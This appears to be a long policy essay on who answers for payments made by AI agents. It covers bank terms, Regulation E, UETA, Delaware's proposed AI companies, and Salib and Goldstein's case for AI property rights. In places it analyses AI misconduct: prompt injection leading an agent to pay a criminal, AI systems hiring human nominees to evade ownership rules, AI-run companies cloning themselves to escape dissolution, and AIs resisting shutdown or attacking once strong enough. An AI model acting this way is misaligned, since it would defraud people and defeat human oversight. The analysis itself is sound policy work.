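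A federal court in California decided that the commission could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, which is a group of people who have joined together for a common purpose without forming a company. The commission had delivered the court papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post on its forum, and the judge also had the commission serve the two founders, who held tokens. Nobody appeared to argue the DAO's side, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment that ordered it to pay a penalty of $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website taken offline. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling because it came from a trial court.

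The case suggests that people can't escape the law just by letting software carry out their decisions. If the program in account 5 sold tokens that let buyers vote on its spending, a court could treat the voters as an association and hold it responsible. But an association needs members, so if the program makes every decision itself, the commission's approach would leave nobody to sue except, perhaps, the person who started the program.

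## Deciding who pays, and what happens to an account nobody answers for

When a program makes a contract, the law in nearly every US state already treats a person as having made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form, calls such a program an "electronic agent". Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a human or with another electronic agent. Two electronic agents can do so even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. If the grocery agent in account 2 orders from a supermarket's automated system, the sale is valid even if neither the shopper nor any employee saw the order.

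Section 9, rather than section 14, determines who has to honour the contract. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act. Under the official comments, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own, because people who use a tool are generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

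The shopper must therefore pay the supermarket, but UETA leaves open whether she can recover any of the money from the company that provides the agent. Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 10 instead of 1 at an automated checkout that offers no chance to correct it. It doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the shopper's own agent. UETA also excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including its rules on bank transfers, so it governs the purchase but not the payment.

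In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislatures that has no force until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This rule is clearer than Ohio's "development, deployment, or operation". If a customer trades with a student's free trading agent, the rule binds the customer, not the student.

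The model law also says that, unless the parties agreed otherwise, a party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the party relying on it knew this or should have known. Suppose the grocery agent orders 400 pineapples for a household that usually buys one. A supermarket that has served the household for years probably couldn't insist on payment, but a wholesaler that had never dealt with the household might be able to.

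Both laws assume that there is a user. The man in account 4 could say that he doesn't use the AI system, but a court would probably hold him to contracts in his name because he let the system use his name. For account 5 there may be no contract, though a seller who has already received the stablecoins is unlikely to care.

### What the banks put in their contracts

The banks that blocked outside agents in October can't detect all of them, so they have also used their contracts to decide who bears the losses. From November 24, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", according to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a stronger section of the full agreement, under which an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank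 does not review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated the information an agent acts on. The agreement's definition of an agent includes non-autonomous software, so a scheduled bookkeeping script might count.

The customer is also responsible when the agent exceeds its authority, and must withdraw that authority in time, keep proof of the withdrawal and show it to the bank on request. Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to tie liability to such proof, according to American Banker, cited by Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. A spokesperson said customers can give and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carried on. Under the terms, she remains liable until she notifies the bank. Changing the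 password would be better evidence than a message to the agent, because the bank has its own record of the change.

Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for humans. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers are responsible for all the actions of their human delegates, "including those you did not want or intend". But each delegate has a separate username, so the bank can tell who made a payment. When an agent uses the customer's own login, there is no such record. Requiring customers to register their agents could fix this, and Wells Fargo has reserved the right to do so.

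According to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), Citi's terms go further and hold customers responsible even if an outside tool leaks their login or a hacker takes it over, but this extra liability doesn't apply when they use Citi's own agents. PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning.

| Bank | Who bears the loss from an outside agent | What else the bank has done |
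| --- | --- | --- |
| Wells Fargo | The customer, even if the agent exceeds its authority | Requires evidence that the customer withdrew the authority |
| Citi | The customer, even if someone hacks the tool | Exempts its own agents |
| PNC | The customer | Restricts unauthorised AI transfers and payments |
| Citizens | The customer | Warned customers by email |

Citi can test and limit its own agents, so it makes some sense for the bank to carry more of their risk. The exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a better one from another company.

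PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, has argued that AI developers should bear the responsibility directly, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). PNC's terms instead leave the loss with the customer, who then has to pursue a developer whose own terms probably limit what she can claim.

### Whether an agent that exceeds its instructions makes an unauthorised payment

In the US, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. Someone who loses a bank card generally risks no more than $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more than $500 if she leaves an unauthorised transfer on her statement unreported for more than 60 days. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, and the Act doesn't let a bank raise them by contract.

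Much therefore depends on what counts as "unauthorised". A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. This excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. For example, the official commentary says that if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given, the consumer is fully liable.

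By analogy, an agent that spends $260 when told to spend $200 has not made an unauthorised payment. But "person" in the regulation means a human or an organisation, so neither the definition nor the exception mentions software. Colliander reports that no court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as a person.

The bank has two good answers to this gap, and the customer loses under both. It could treat the agent as her tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity, which would mean she started the transfer herself. Or it could treat the agent's provider as the person who received the login.

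She has a much better case if a criminal steals her login from the provider. The commentary treats transfers as unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery, so Citi may find its term on hacked tools hard to enforce. Prompt injection, where hidden text makes the agent pay a criminal, is less clear because the customer never gave the criminal access, but the agent that made the payment had it. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, warns that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help.

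| What happened | Probable result for a consumer under Regulation E |
| --- | --- |
| The agent spends $260 instead of $200 | The customer pays |
| The customer tells only the agent to stop, and it pays again | The customer pays |
| The customer tells the bank to end the agent's access, and the agent pays again | Unauthorised |
| A criminal steals the login from the agent's provider | Unauthorised |
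| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a criminal | Unsettled |

Wells Fargo's rule about notifying the bank follows the regulation quite closely. Its demand for evidence goes beyond the regulation, because the Act puts the burden on the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. The owner of account 3 has no $50 limit and could lose the whole $50,000.

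California is looking into whether major banks' new terms unfairly shift losses to customers who give AI agents access, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) describes the same concern among regulators more widely. In August, Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who now runs California's consumer agency, had already announced that the agency would investigate whether businesses' use of AI undermines consumer protections (Orrick, 2026). Most of the banks involved have national charters, which restrict a state's power to inspect them, but the state can still sue them under many of its own laws. Financial services lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights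 Loom*.

California's inquiry has not reached a finding, and the state might conclude that the terms mostly restate federal law. The real problem may be that federal law gives the customer no remedy when her agent simply makes a bad decision.

### Who can prevent a loss, and who can pay for it

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to plan a family vacation for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The usual rules on disputed payments offer little help, because every payment was authorised and every seller delivered what the agent ordered.

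Wagman, who founded an AI company, suggests assigning each kind of loss in advance to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The card industry did this when it introduced chips. A shop or bank that hadn't adopted them had to cover certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade.

| Candidate | What it can prevent | What it can pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account holder | Large losses, by setting limits and reading statements | No more than her savings |
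| Agent provider | Misread instructions, hijacking and leaked logins | A lot if it is Meta, perhaps nothing if it is a start-up |
| Bank | Payments after a cancellation, or beyond a limit it can see | Almost anything |
| Model developer | Faults in the model that testing would reveal | A lot, unless it is a student giving code away |

The bank is the easiest to collect from, but it can't tell whether a family wanted a different weekend from the one the agent booked. The provider can see both the instruction and the booking, and it can make the agent ask before buying anything nonrefundable. The provider should probably pay when an agent breaks a recorded instruction, and the account holder should pay when the agent did what she asked and she regrets it.

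Signed mandates would make this division easier to apply. If a mandate limits the grocery agent to $200 and a payment company releases $260, that company should cover the extra $60, because it could have declined the payment. If the agent stays within $200 but buys dog food for a family with no dog, the mandate doesn't settle who should pay. The family would need some other record of what it wanted, such as a chat log, which the provider would usually hold. A statute should therefore require the provider to keep that record and give the customer a copy.

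The model developer's share of liability is the hardest to decide. A provider may add its own instructions and tools to a model, and the developer can't check how all of them work together. Making the developer pay for every bad booking would mostly raise the price of models. It makes more sense for the provider to compensate the customer and then recover the money from the developer if the model was defective. Both companies have lawyers, so they are better able to dispute the defect than a customer whose booking went wrong.

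None of this does much for strangers who lose money to account 4, because the man may have nothing to give them.

### What it would take to deter the man in account 4

The man earns $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. Suppose the fine for lending his name is $20,000 and he has a 2% chance of being caught each year. The fine then costs him an average of $400 a year, so he is still $3,200 ahead.

The expected fine has to reach $3,600 to wipe out his gain. Either the chance of being caught has to rise to 18%, because 18% of $20,000 is $3,600, or the fine has to rise to $180,000. He almost certainly can't pay $180,000. If a court could take only $5,000 from him, he loses at most $5,000 whatever fine the statute sets, and the chance of being caught would have to be 72%.

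| Fee per month | Most a court could collect | Chance of being caught each year that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 | $5,000 | 72% |
| $300 | $20,000 | 18% |
| $600 | $20,000 | 36% |
| $300 | $180,000 | 2% |

The third row is a problem because an AI system with a good income can pay more, so a fine works rather like a tax on names.

An 18% chance is achievable for some accounts. In the earlier example of a search aimed at accounts that rent computing power or hire workers, 238 of the 500 nominal owners in the searched group remained under suspicion. If prosecutors proved 90 of those cases each year, the 500 people in that group would face an 18% chance, while the 500 outside it would face none.

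Prison is a penalty even for people who can't pay a fine, and the law already allows it for political donations made in another person's name. But recruiters look for desperate people, such as the homeless men and women in the Bronx case. Long prison sentences for them would be harsh, and the AI system could still hire someone else.

A reward could do more, because the man is the one person who always knows about the arrangement. Suppose he could report it, avoid the fine and receive 20% of the money left in the account after its creditors had been paid. For a $50,000 account with no debts, that would be $10,000, or nearly three years' fees. Whoever or whatever hired him would have to expect from the start that he might report the arrangement, and the risk would grow with the balance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays some whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects.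 People might set up accounts just to report them, so the reward should not go to anyone who proposed the arrangement or supplied the money.

### Bonds, insurance, caps and duties on banks

A bond makes sure there is money to collect. Before an account holder could connect an agent, a surety company would promise to pay up to, say, $20,000 for losses or fines. If it had to pay, it would try to recover the money from the holder, so it would have a reason to examine him first. US states already require bonds from companies that transmit money. A provider could post one bond covering all its users, which would spare the grocery shopper the paperwork.

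However, a bond secures payment of the penalty without making detection more likely. If the AI system supplies $20,000 as security on the man's behalf and the chance of detection stays at 2%, the expected loss is still $400 a year. The bond also stops the system from spending that $20,000, which may matter more.

Insurance would compensate strangers whom an agent harms, and Wagman expects a market for it once the law makes clear who bears which loss. An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if an agent's owner never looks at the account. But insurers set premiums by the risk of claims, so they may be willing to cover account 4 even with no human behind it, provided it pays its bills and harms nobody.

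A balance cap more directly addresses the worry about AI systems holding a lot of money. Suppose an account that an agent can use without a bond could hold at most $1,000. To keep $1 million, an AI system would need 1,000 names, and their fees would take 30% of the money every month. With a $10,000 cap, it would need 100 names and pay 3% a month. The law would also have to cap monthly payments, because a large sum could otherwise pass through an account without staying there. The grocery agent could manage under the lower cap, but the firm in account 3 would need a bond or an exemption.

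Duties on banks make it more likely that wrongdoers are caught. The California Assembly's *AB 2674* (2026) would require banks to take preventive measures against suspicious transactions, such as training employees to recognise scams. A drafter could adapt this kind of duty to AI agents, though the bill isn't about them. BillTrack50 summarises a bill of this type that gives a harmed customer 60 days to complain that the bank missed a required measure. The bank must then investigate and, if it did miss one, refund the transaction with interest to avoid liability.

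Britain has gone further since October 2024 by requiring banks to refund most people who are tricked into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's banks split the cost, so a bank that keeps a money mule as a customer can expect to pay part of the refunds. This rule would help with account 4 only if someone had been tricked into sending it money.

A heavy penalty could also make banks drop honest customers. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from an account and would owe $50,000 for each nominal owner it missed. It would lose money on average by keeping any customer with more than a 0.4% chance of being a nominal owner. In the first detection example, 4.5% of the people still under suspicion after an interview were nominal owners. The bank would close all 10,475 of their accounts, about 10,000 of which belonged to genuine owners. A better rule would exempt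 a bank from the penalty if it carried out specified checks, even if it still missed some nominal owners.

### When no answerable person comes forward

Some accounts will have nobody whom a bank or court can hold responsible. The named owner may have vanished, or the only person who admits to a connection to the account may fail the control test. A statute needs a procedure for the money in these accounts. One possible procedure follows, and its time periods are only suggested.

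1. The bank suspends the agent's access but leaves the account open. It writes to the owner by post, phones, and contacts anyone the owner has named for emergencies.
2. After 30 days without an answer, the bank freezes the account, except for payments such as rent, medical bills, wages and child support. A court can order an earlier freeze if the agent is moving money quickly.
3. The bank and the state publish a notice. Anyone with a claim has 180 days to come forward in person and show that they control the account, or that they own the money and will take control.
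4. If nobody succeeds, a court appoints a custodian, who pays genuine debts and keeps the rest safe.
5. After three years the money goes to the state's unclaimed-property office, where an owner or heir can still claim it.
6. A court orders forfeiture only if it finds that the money came from a crime or was meant for one, or that someone knowingly used the account to evade the rule.

The first step must not depend on email. An agent that can read the owner's messages could answer the bank's letter very politely.

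Most of these powers exist in some form. Banks can suspend an agent under their contracts, and Wells Fargo has reserved the right to block outside tools. US courts appoint receivers to look after disputed property, and conservators to manage the affairs of adults who can't do so themselves. State unclaimed-property offices generally hold money for its owner indefinitely.

Civil forfeiture better suits accounts with no known owner, because the government brings the case against the property itself. In 2020 the US Department of Justice filed such a case against 280 cryptocurrency accounts it linked to thefts by North Korean hackers. Britain has a quicker version for bank accounts. A court can freeze an account on suspicion that the money is linked to unlawful conduct, and a senior officer can then give notice of forfeiture. If nobody objects within a period of at least 30 days, the state takes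 the money without a trial.

Both powers require a link to unlawful conduct. If an account's money is earned honestly, there is no such link unless the legislature makes it unlawful to run an account with no controlling person. The statute should do this expressly, so that prosecutors don't have to stretch an existing offence.

The man in account 4 would answer the letter, because someone pays him to. If he then failed the control test, giving him the balance would be a mistake, because people might rent out their names in the hope of being caught and keeping the money. The court should send the money to a custodian, except for any reward he earns by reporting the arrangement himself.

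Account 5 has no postal address, so the state could publish its notice and attach a message to a tiny payment into the wallet. An issuer could freeze any stablecoins in the meantime. Tether, the company behind USDT, can also destroy coins in a frozen wallet and issue new ones to the authorities, so a custodian wouldn't need the key. Bitcoin has no issuer, so the court could reach only the server and the people who deal with the program. A signature from the wallet's key should not be enough to prove a claim, since someone hired to make the claim could supply one.

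The greatest danger is to honest people who can't answer. Suppose the owner of account 3 has a stroke. Her agent goes on paying suppliers, nobody reads the summaries, and she doesn't reply to the bank. Her account now looks AI-controlled from the outside, and by the definition used here it is, until somebody takes over. She has done nothing wrong, and a complete freeze could put her employees out of work.

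More people like her than nominal owners would fail to reply. In the detection example, 10,000 genuine owners and 475 nominal owners remained under suspicion. If 1% of the genuine owners are in hospital, abroad or dead, 100 of them won't reply. If 5% of the nominal owners have disappeared, that adds about 24. About four in five silent accounts would then belong to honest people or their heirs, and a rule that forfeited silent accounts would mostly take their money.

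A court should have to look for a relative, a guardian or someone with a power of attorney before it appoints a custodian, and give an absent owner a lawyer before it orders forfeiture. The custodian of a working business should be able to keep it running, with or without the AI agent. Forfeited money should go to the state's general budget after creditors have been paid, because an agency that keeps what it seizes has a reason not to search hard for the owner.

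## Whether a ban can be more than a requirement that someone is liable

On an ordinary day, a bank sees the same things in accounts 3 and 4: a verified customer, a valid signature and payments that an AI system chose. A sceptic could use this to argue that a ban on AI-controlled accounts can never do more than a liable-principal requirement:

1. People must stay free to let AI agents spend their money.
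2. An enforcer can't observe who decides an account's payments, only whose name is on the account and what that person signed.
3. A rule can forbid an account only if an enforcer can tell it apart from the accounts that the rule allows.
4. Any enforceable ban therefore allows every account with a named, liable person behind it, so it is a liable-principal requirement under another name.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

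Few people would reject premise 1, but it rules out only a flat ban on delegation. It still allows limits, because a shopper whose agent may spend at most $500 a week is still free to delegate.

Premise 2 is nearly true when the payment is made but often false later. Investigators may find the messages that the man in account 4 received, or a record of his $300, much as federal agents found Abramski's receipt.

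Premise 3 is the weakest, because laws often forbid things that officials usually fail to detect, such as bribery. Under a ban, the targeted search described earlier could give some nominal owners an 18% chance of punishment each year. Under a liable-principal requirement, their chance would be zero however good the investigators are, because they would have broken no rule.

The argument also leaves out facts that an enforcer can observe without knowing who decides the payments, such as the size of a payment, what it buys, whether a person has a copy of the key, and what kind of agent a company sells. A rule about any of these can forbid an account even if a rich and honest person is liable for it.

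### Five rules that go beyond liability

Suppose a wealthy company starts the program in account 5, registers as the organisation liable for it and sets aside $1 million for claims. That satisfies a liable-principal requirement, although nobody can stop the program from spending its money. Anyone who objects to this arrangement needs a rule about something other than liability. The table shows what five such rules would do. It leaves out account 1, where a person already approves every basket. The numbers are only examples.

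| Rule | 2. Groceries | 3. Firm's $50,000 | 4. Man paid $300 | 5. Program's wallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves each payment above $500 | No change | The owner approves the larger bills | He approves whatever appears | Blocked only where sellers check for approval |
| Agents may spend $1,000 a week per person | No change | Needs an exemption | Each hired name is worth less | Little effect, since the wallet has no name |
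| No AI system may have a key that no person can use | No change | No change | No change | Forbidden |
| No company may sell agents that run without a reachable user | The shopper confirms once a month | The agent pauses if the owner falls ill | No change while he answers | Affected only if it relies on such a company |
| Agents may not buy computing power or hire workers | No change | The owner buys these herself | He has to buy these himself | Loses its supplies if sellers comply |

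An approval threshold burdens shoppers much less than having to approve every payment, which Bank of America prefers. However, an agent could split a $5,000 server bill into ten payments of $500, so the threshold would have to apply to the total paid to the same seller.

The larger problem is that people can start approving requests automatically. Suppose the owner of account 3 gets 15 requests a month and one in 200 is wrong. She would see a wrong one about every 13 months, after approving about 200 good ones. If a lower threshold raised the number to 150 requests a month, she would see a wrong one about every six weeks, but reviewing them at a minute each would take two and a half hours a month. The interviews by Bollinger and colleagues suggest that her attention would fade fastest if her agent worked well, though they are professional opinion, not measurement. A high threshold is therefore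 better than a low one.

The bank could test her by occasionally inserting a fake request, as airports do when they show screeners images of weapons that aren't there. This would work badly on account 4, because the AI system can tell the man to reject any payment it didn't request. He might therefore pass more often than she does.

A spending cap works even when nobody is watching. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software design can address some worries about AI agents more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. For example, if a card has a $1,000 limit, the issuer's computer will decline an 11th $100 payment whatever the agent says.

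The cap should apply to each person, though, not to each agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems can copy, split and merge at will, and that a "single" agent is often several models working together. In one of their examples, 18 copies of Claude start as identical programs and then have separate tasks and memories. If the law counted them as 18 agents, they would have 18 budgets. A cap for each person avoids the need to count agents, but banks would have to compare records to enforce it. The cap would also stop an agent from booking a $5,000 vacation unless the family paid for it another way.

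A ban on account keys that no person can use would have almost no effect on ordinary users, since shoppers pay by card. It would forbid a wealthy company's program from holding such a key even though someone is liable for what the program does. The ban should cover only keys that AI systems use, because a broader one could also cover some smart contracts that hold pooled money under fixed rules and give nobody a key to it. Whoever starts or hosts the program would have to comply, and could do so by keeping the power to withdraw the money.

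The rule about reachable users would require companies that sell agents to pause an agent if its user didn't respond for, say, 30 days. Users would soon confirm without thinking, but this matters less than with payments because the confirmation only has to show that the user is there. The rule is easy to enforce against Meta, but it is nearly useless against free software because anyone who downloads the student's trading agent can delete the pause.

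Closing categories of purchase to agents would most directly address the original worry, that AI systems will buy their own computers and hire their own help. Of the five rules, it would also cost software companies the most, because their agents have good reasons to rent servers. An agent could get round the ban by buying gift cards at a supermarket and spending them on computing power, so the seller of computing power would have to make sure that a person placed the order.

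All five rules forbid something that a liable-principal requirement allows, which is enough to refute the sceptic's argument. But the man in account 4 can comply with all of them by doing in person whatever they require a person to do, so the control test is still needed to catch him.

### When the person who answers is a company

Under the law of agency, a principal has to be a legal person, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. A company is a legal person, although a program isn't, so a rule that requires a liable principal and accepts organisations would accept a company even if software ran it.

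The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that US law already allows a company with no humans in it. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners, called members, aren't normally liable for its debts. An operating agreement sets out how the LLC works. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, describes a method that amounts to four steps:

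1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to act on a program's output. This is less exotic than it sounds, because some businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that only software calculates.
3. The agreement also provides that the LLC will continue if it has no members.
4. The person leaves. Nobody is left to change the agreement, and the program runs a company that can own property, make contracts and sue.

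The program doesn't have to be clever. In *In the Company of Robots* (2021), Bayern notes that the method works whatever the software's "intelligence".

Most of the legal doubt concerns step 3. More than 20 states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute sets the period at 180 days but expressly lets the operating agreement set a different one.

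Bayern doubts that a court would find a way to stop this, as lawyers often say it would, and asks who would bring the case. A woman who sells her house to an LLC and later learns that software runs it has already been paid, so it would be odd to give her the house back as well. This argument is persuasive for private sales but less so for the state, since an attorney general or tax office might have good reasons to challenge such a company. A legislature could also end the debate by making the 90-day limit compulsory.

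Bayern's other reply is harder to answer. Even if every LLC had to have a member, one cooperative human would be enough, and a contract could forbid that human to change the operating agreement. An LLC could also have thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. Bayern sees no clear line between an "autonomous" company and a "nearly autonomous" one. The cooperative human is in the same position as the man in account 4, except that a company is involved, so requiring a member would not ensure that anyone is in charge.

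Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that Bayern's method works. But LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because a program has no body to arrest and doesn't fear death. The company would give the program an identity to trade under and hide that it is a program. US states would struggle to prevent this, since they compete to charter companies and can't tell who controls the ones they have chartered. If one state tightened its rules, a company could move to another.

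The point about detection still holds, because the Treasury has exempted US companies from the ownership reports that Congress ordered in 2021. But a company also needs somewhere to keep its money. A bank that looked for the human owner of a memberless LLC should find nobody, which is a good reason to refuse the account. The program would then need a stablecoin wallet or a hired manager, and the earlier rules about both would apply.

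Punishing such a company could also be difficult. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. If a court dissolved one company, a copy of its program could keep operating through another, using any money the first had transferred before it was dissolved.

A liable-principal requirement should therefore include tracing the chain of companies to a human who passes the control test. The rule could also require the company to have enough money to pay for the harm it might do.

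### Delaware's plan for AI-run companies

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, would require the money under a draft act from June. The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. An AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026), but it could not be a bank.

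Each AIC would have exactly one member, who signs the founding certificate under penalty of perjury. If the member died or went bankrupt and nobody took over, the AIC would dissolve. The operating agreement couldn't change this, so the draft closes the gap that Bayern found. The member would also have to supply enough cash to meet a minimum set by Delaware's Secretary of State, and add more if the AIC ran short. Creditors could enforce this duty, which makes the draft much stronger than Ohio's HB 469, under which a company with $100 could be the responsible person.

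In return, the member of an AIC with enough capital generally isn't liable for what the agent does. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter, said that this protection is the incentive to take part (Spotlight Delaware, 2026).

The weakness is that the member need not be a human. The draft defines a member as an individual or a Delaware company, but AICs would at first exist only within a supervised trial open only to organisations, and the applicant becomes the member. So no AIC in the trial would have a human member, and an LLC whose own member was another LLC could qualify. The draft does require an individual as the "member representative", but this person need not own or control anything. An applicant must swear that it can terminate the agent, which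 covers one condition of the control test, but the draft doesn't require anyone to review the payments.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defend the plan in a Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would run the trial, and John Nay heads the company Norm Ai. They argue that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The argument is good when an AIC has plenty of capital. If the harm exceeds that capital, however, the company cannot pay for the rest, and limited liability protects the people who profited from it.

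On October 26 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that no legislator had introduced the bill as of November 19. Quinn also points out that the bill would exempt many of the companies' records from public disclosure, which would make it hard for outsiders to find out who was behind the members.

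### Who signed the papers

Several reports from 2026 describe AI agents that run or form companies. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop that opened in April as an experiment. Quinn reports that Luna sets prices, orders stock and hires staff. These are a manager's tasks, and doing them does not make Luna the shop's founder or owner.

A company called Naïve advertises a service that forms an LLC for an AI "employee". In its announcement, the company complains that rival services all need a human founder and that "agents can't sign a paper". But its own service also appears to need a human. The agent may fill in the forms, but the first of the three steps requires every founder to open a link and verify their identity.

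Voss Consulting Group's *Day 1* goes further, with an AI narrator that describes deciding to start a consulting firm and file for an LLC in Wyoming on a total budget of under $300. The only evidence is the firm's own website, and the firm has a reason to tell this story because it advertises its AI consulting. Without the filing, readers can't know whether a human signed it.

*Zero Human Companies & AI-Driven Autonomous Businesses* (DeVaul and GLaDOS, 2026) surveyed such businesses in March and found that most were one person using agents to do the work of 10 to 15 people. The survey is also self-published, and agents have improved since then, but its findings fit the other reports. None of these reports documents a company whose papers no human signed, but Bayern's method also starts with a human signature, so it matters more whether the human is still involved a year later.

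### The case for letting AI systems own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue instead that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, because this would make them less dangerous to people. Their proposal concerns systems at least as capable as humans that can plan strategically, have some power in the world and have goals that conflict with ours, not shopping agents.

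They argue that under present law, the owner of such a system would want to switch it off or reprogram it. The system would expect this and try to prevent it, which would give humans more reason to act quickly. Both sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the dilemma, and each cell gives the humans' payoff first.

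| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system does not attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI system with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, since humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable. Trade could help because both sides gain from it. Humans might provide computing power in return for a cancer cure, and then make another deal. If such deals are worth 10 to each side over the years, each side's payoff from peace rises from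 3 to 13, which is more than the 5 it would get from attacking a peaceful partner. The AI system would have no reason to trust these deals unless it could enforce contracts and keep property. Their *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, from Windfall Trust, adds that these rights would also lead to better economic outcomes.

Property would also give the AI system something to lose, since a court can't fine a program that owns nothing. Delaware's AICs would not give the system anything to lose, because the profits and any remaining assets belong to the member.

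Trade makes peace possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the better choice, since a payoff of 1 is more than 0. Peace also depends on the gain from attacking staying below 13. An AI system could trade peacefully for years, buy computing power with its earnings, and attack once it had enough to win easily. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power. They reply that the incentives to cooperate are robust, and that where the rights make any difference, they should on average make people safer. Whether they are right depends on which grows faster, the value of future trade or the value of winning a fight, and nobody knows this for systems that don't exist yet.

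LoPucki takes nearly the opposite view, since he regards accumulated wealth and a legal identity as part of the danger. The law professor Sital Kalantry told SAN that if the law made a self-driving car a person, a victim might be unable to recover damages from the company that built it. A legislature could avoid that by keeping the builder liable as well. Copying is harder to deal with, because a fine deters an AI system only if the system that did the harm is the one that pays, and a program that can move its money to a copy of itself has much less to lose. Salib and Goldstein are familiar with this problem and wrote about it with Yonathan Arbel in *How to Count AIs*.

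The proposal also conflicts with the state laws that deny AI systems personhood. The Regulatory Review reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that the law violates the separation of powers.

A legislature can't easily compromise between this proposal and a ban by giving an AI system a small fund that a person can take back. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on the system being able to count on keeping its property, which it couldn't do if the person could withdraw the money at any time. If the person gives up that power, the fund becomes an AI-controlled account.
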